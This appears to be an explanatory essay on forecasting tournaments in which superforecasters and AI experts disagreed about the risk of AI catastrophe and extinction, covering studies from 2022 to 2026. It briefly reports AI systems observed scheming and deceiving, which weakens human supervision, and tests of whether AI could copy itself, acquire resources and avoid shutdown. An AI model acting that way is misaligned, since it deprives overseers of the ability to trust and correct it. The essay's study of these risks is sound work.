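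By James's reasoning, a harmful incident would not necessarily raise the forecast, because the response to it might offset the bad news. Most of the other sceptics disagreed. The institute asked participants how their forecasts would change if there were "warning shots" by 2030, meaning harmful incidents of increasing severity but short of a global disaster. Eight of the 11 sceptics would have become more worried and two less worried. Four of the seven worried participants who answered would have become less worried. Some of the people most afraid of AI therefore trusted humanity to learn from accidents at least as much as the typical sceptic did.

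### Whether people would keep control

Many forecasters expected people to prevent AI from being able to do such harm. One team wrote that a human would always be involved in important decisions. A forecaster on another team saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear war would still involve delays even if decisions were faster, and a misread sensor could be disastrous.

Others expected governments to pass laws as the danger became clearer. One suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could restrict those researchers to safer work. Several pointed to the growth of safety research, and one team thought forecasters tended to underestimate defences when they had no base rate.

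The opposing forecasters thought people would hand over control to AI because it was convenient and efficient. They also worried that companies would put profit first, and that the public might dismiss the danger because it sounded strange. One forecaster doubted that safety research was keeping up. In a tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind, participants had underestimated progress on most AI tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

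In the follow-up, sceptics argued that governments are usually good at regulation, and participants discussed self-driving cars, which regulators had arguably slowed down. Worried participants replied that countries had acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and that governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong. Self-driving cars are a weak precedent for AGI because regulators can keep cars off their own country's roads, but a dangerous AI system built abroad could still harm that country.

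Both groups still thought regulation could matter. The study asked participants to suppose that a forecasting question about AI regulation by 2030 had come out "yes". All 11 worried participants and six of the 11 sceptics would have lowered their estimates of the risk. The other five sceptics would not have changed theirs, perhaps because they already expected regulation or thought the danger too small for it to matter.

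James also described a "warning paradox". His forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, which made him expect them to work hard on the problem. If everyone relaxed after reading his forecast, the low number would no longer be justified.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Those who doubted that regulation was possible were too pessimistic, though it is too early to know how much these powers reduce the risk.

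The expectation that a human would always be involved has less support. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had observed AI that could scheme and deceive. More autonomous systems act with less human supervision, and deceptive ones would make the remaining supervision less reliable.

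## Distrust of speculative arguments, and whether anything changed minds

Many superforecasters distrusted the kind of reasoning behind warnings that AI is dangerous. Nobody has seen an AI system try to wipe out humanity, so the case for worry depends on step-by-step arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Sceptics thought such arguments usually turn out wrong, and some thought the best-known people making them had not earned much trust.

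### Arguments with many steps

The organisers showed participants several earlier estimates of the risk from AI, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He split the argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones were true. He put 65% on it becoming feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, 80% on people having strong incentives to build them, 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% on some of these systems seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%, and getting from enormous damage to the end of humanity takes further steps.

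Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of several steps can reach very different totals without disagreeing much about any single step. If extinction requires six steps, a forecaster who gives each a 40% chance arrives at 0.4%, and one who gives each a 56% chance arrives at 3%. Those totals are almost exactly the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts, though nobody knows how many participants reasoned this way.

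Worried participants in the 2023 follow-up study applied the same argument to survival. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that survival also depends on many things going right. If humanity needed six safeguards to hold, and each had a 90% chance of holding, its chance of surviving would be only 53%. The multiplication works equally well for extinction and survival, so it can't show which description fits AI better. A forecaster who multiplies guesses about six future events to reach a tiny probability is also relying on speculative reasoning.

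In the rationales that Hadshar collected, two members of one team argued against giving much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They said he was extremely confident, made unsubstantiated claims and had a record of wrong predictions. Even if all of that is true, it is a poor reason for choosing 0.38% over the AI experts' median of 3%. That median was far below Yudkowsky's view, so most of the experts had evidently not taken his word for it.

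Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought people were underestimating AI in 2022, wrote afterwards that many of the other superforecasters took its recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could see why someone who followed AI through the headlines would think so, after 75 years of progress falling behind predictions, but he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected that they had similar doubts they never got round to describing.

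The suspicion of hype has held up poorly. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had found that both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters.

### How much caution is reasonable

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the follow-up, readers argued about this distrust of speculative arguments. One thought the worried side relied on long arguments only because it was predicting a break with the past. In this reader's view, people who expect a change have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to history. Another reader agreed but said this didn't help the worried side, because positions that are hard to argue for are usually false. This reader thought an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record probably isn't good enough. They added that AI safety researchers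 have a motive to believe in the risk, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

These are good reasons for a low starting estimate, but less good reasons for keeping it low until somebody demonstrates the danger, because that policy is safe only if the demonstration comes well before the disaster. In 1935 the case for an atomic bomb within ten years also depended on a series of untested steps. People remember that case because it proved right, and they have forgotten most of the ones that proved wrong. One sceptic in the follow-up cited the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000, as a disaster that existed mainly in theory. But programmers had spent years fixing the fault, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the warnings were mistaken.

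### Four months without agreement

Karger (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that there was "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament, and superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about AI at the end. Participants had strong incentives to persuade one another, and ideal reasoners would have treated the other side's opinion as evidence and moved towards it.

In the 2025 journal version, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants sought evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they faced little risk of an embarrassing result. The researchers note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk, who also overestimated other people's worry, made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

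This is plausible, but the evidence concerns only one side. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in 2060 should make extreme long-range forecasts and ordinary short-range ones, so the pattern fits a sincere, careful believer as well as a biased one. The lack of feedback also protected the sceptics from embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100, especially since nobody would be left to correct them if humanity had gone extinct.

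McCluskey offers a more mundane explanation, that the tournament spread the debate over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, and he thought discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. Other participants recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone was tired and they didn't have to post. A biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's numbers on AI.

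### Biased experts or uninformed superforecasters

Some readers thought the gap reflected who the experts were, since people who fear that AI will end the world are more likely to study it and to spend four months in a tournament about existential risk. Consistent with this, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Such selection could explain why the experts' forecast was high, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. People who study a danger closely may worry about it because of what they have learned. These experts also weren't pessimistic about everything, as their forecasts for natural risks showed.

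A related suggestion is that the experts anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they had just seen. Four of the seven earlier estimates on the organisers' list were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. But the superforecasters saw the same list, so anchoring explains the gap only if they were much better at ignoring it. The list could also have lowered the experts' forecasts. One participant, who had put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that people treated Ord's 10% as the extreme view and were reluctant to go above it.

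The rival explanation is that superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suspected that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had never encountered the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. One of the superforecasters' predictions is some evidence of ignorance. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, compared with the experts' $65 million, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million.

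On the other hand, forecasting the risk takes more than knowing how to train a model. It also requires judging whether governments would notice a hostile AI and defeat it, which is a question about world politics and war and so closer to what superforecasters are good at. People in both camps also complained that participants knew too little about machine learning. A sceptic found that most of the worried camp had only a superficial grasp of it, and McCluskey, who was in the worried camp, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise.

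### The 2023 follow-up

The institute designed the follow-up partly to test whether more contact with the arguments would close the gap. The 11 sceptics had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and defended the figure well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study, compared with 31 for the worried participants. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and held regular video calls with members of the worried group.

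The study's definition of existential catastrophe included extinction and any collapse that, starting before 2100, kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This is slightly broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, but it still leaves out a future in which billions of people live under permanent AI rule.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried participants |
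|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the worried group ended up almost in agreement, but the groups' median forecasts hardly moved. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, so news from outside the study influenced the six at least as much as the debate did.

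Each side could summarise the other's arguments in much the same terms as the people who held them, which Rosenberg and colleagues took as moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides didn't understand each other. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried side's arguments left out the point that survival also requires many things to go right. The study was an unusually hard test of whether minds could change, because the institute had picked sceptics who already had a well-argued position to defend. A typical superforecaster might have changed their forecast more.

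The sceptics' final forecast of 0.12% implies very strong distrust of the worried side's assessment. If a sceptic thought there was a 10% chance that the worried side had assessed the evidence correctly and that the right answer was 20%, that possibility alone would add two percentage points to the forecast. A forecast of 0.12% allows a chance of at most 0.6%. For the tournament, where the AI experts said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, the same calculation allows a chance of nearly 13%, which is a much more ordinary degree of doubt. Sceptics can fairly object that this method lets anyone with a large enough number raise everybody else's forecast. Still, giving the other side at most a 0.6% chance of being right takes a lot of confidence in one's own judgment on a subject where, as several sceptics said, long-range forecasts are unreliable.

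Participants and researchers then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups' views closer together. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 33. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

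That sounds weak, but part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Someone who says 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that a discovery will raise their forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already makes up the whole 0.1%. Anyone with a very low forecast must therefore expect most future evidence to change it very little.

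The questions that mattered most to the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Theoretical arguments had not moved the sceptics, but they said demonstrations would. Both groups would also find it very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume their peers had learned something new.

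Differences over the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. McCluskey had guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from differing views of how powerful it would become this century. These dates support his guess better than the forecasts of AGI do.

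The study also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. These included extinction through AI, a halving of the population because AI had the wrong goals, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. People who rejected every speculative argument about AI probably wouldn't have given a figure as high as 30%. The sceptics' very low figure for existential catastrophe depends heavily on the cutoff date and on how severe a harm must be to count.

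Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the dispute often reflected broader differences in outlook, such as how fast the world usually changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps. They don't know whether these differences would appear in debates about other subjects. If the worried group trusts long arguments only when they concern AI, that trust looks more like special pleading than a general philosophy.

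### The odds in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its expert panel, LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about moderately large accidents and attacks. They gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

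The panel also forecast the risk of catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament. The institute's post gives these figures only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have changed their 2022 forecast of 2.13%. The figures show how much the experts' answers depended on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

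Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same kind of event. The published figure is the median of their forecasts.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
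| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these forecasts are of extinction, and they come from different groups, so the table can't show whether anyone changed their mind. If a catastrophe led to extinction as often as the 2022 forecasts implied (18% to 25% of the time), the LEAP experts' 5% would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 1%.

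The LEAP experts' estimate of 5% is less than half the tournament AI experts' estimate, despite four years of faster progress than almost anyone had expected. The tournament may have attracted unusually worried experts, though other differences between the panels could also explain the gap. The assumed scenario affects the estimates about as much as the choice of panel does. The 2026 experts' estimates are similar to those of the 2022 superforecasters if they assume slow progress, and close to those of the 2022 AI experts if they assume rapid progress.

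The AI models' forecasts of the risk were higher than the human experts', but they varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. In July 2026 a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but that result, like the superforecasters' own record, comes from short-range questions. The models were also presumably trained on much of what people have published about AI risk, which may be part of the reason their forecasts are close to the 2022 experts' 12%.
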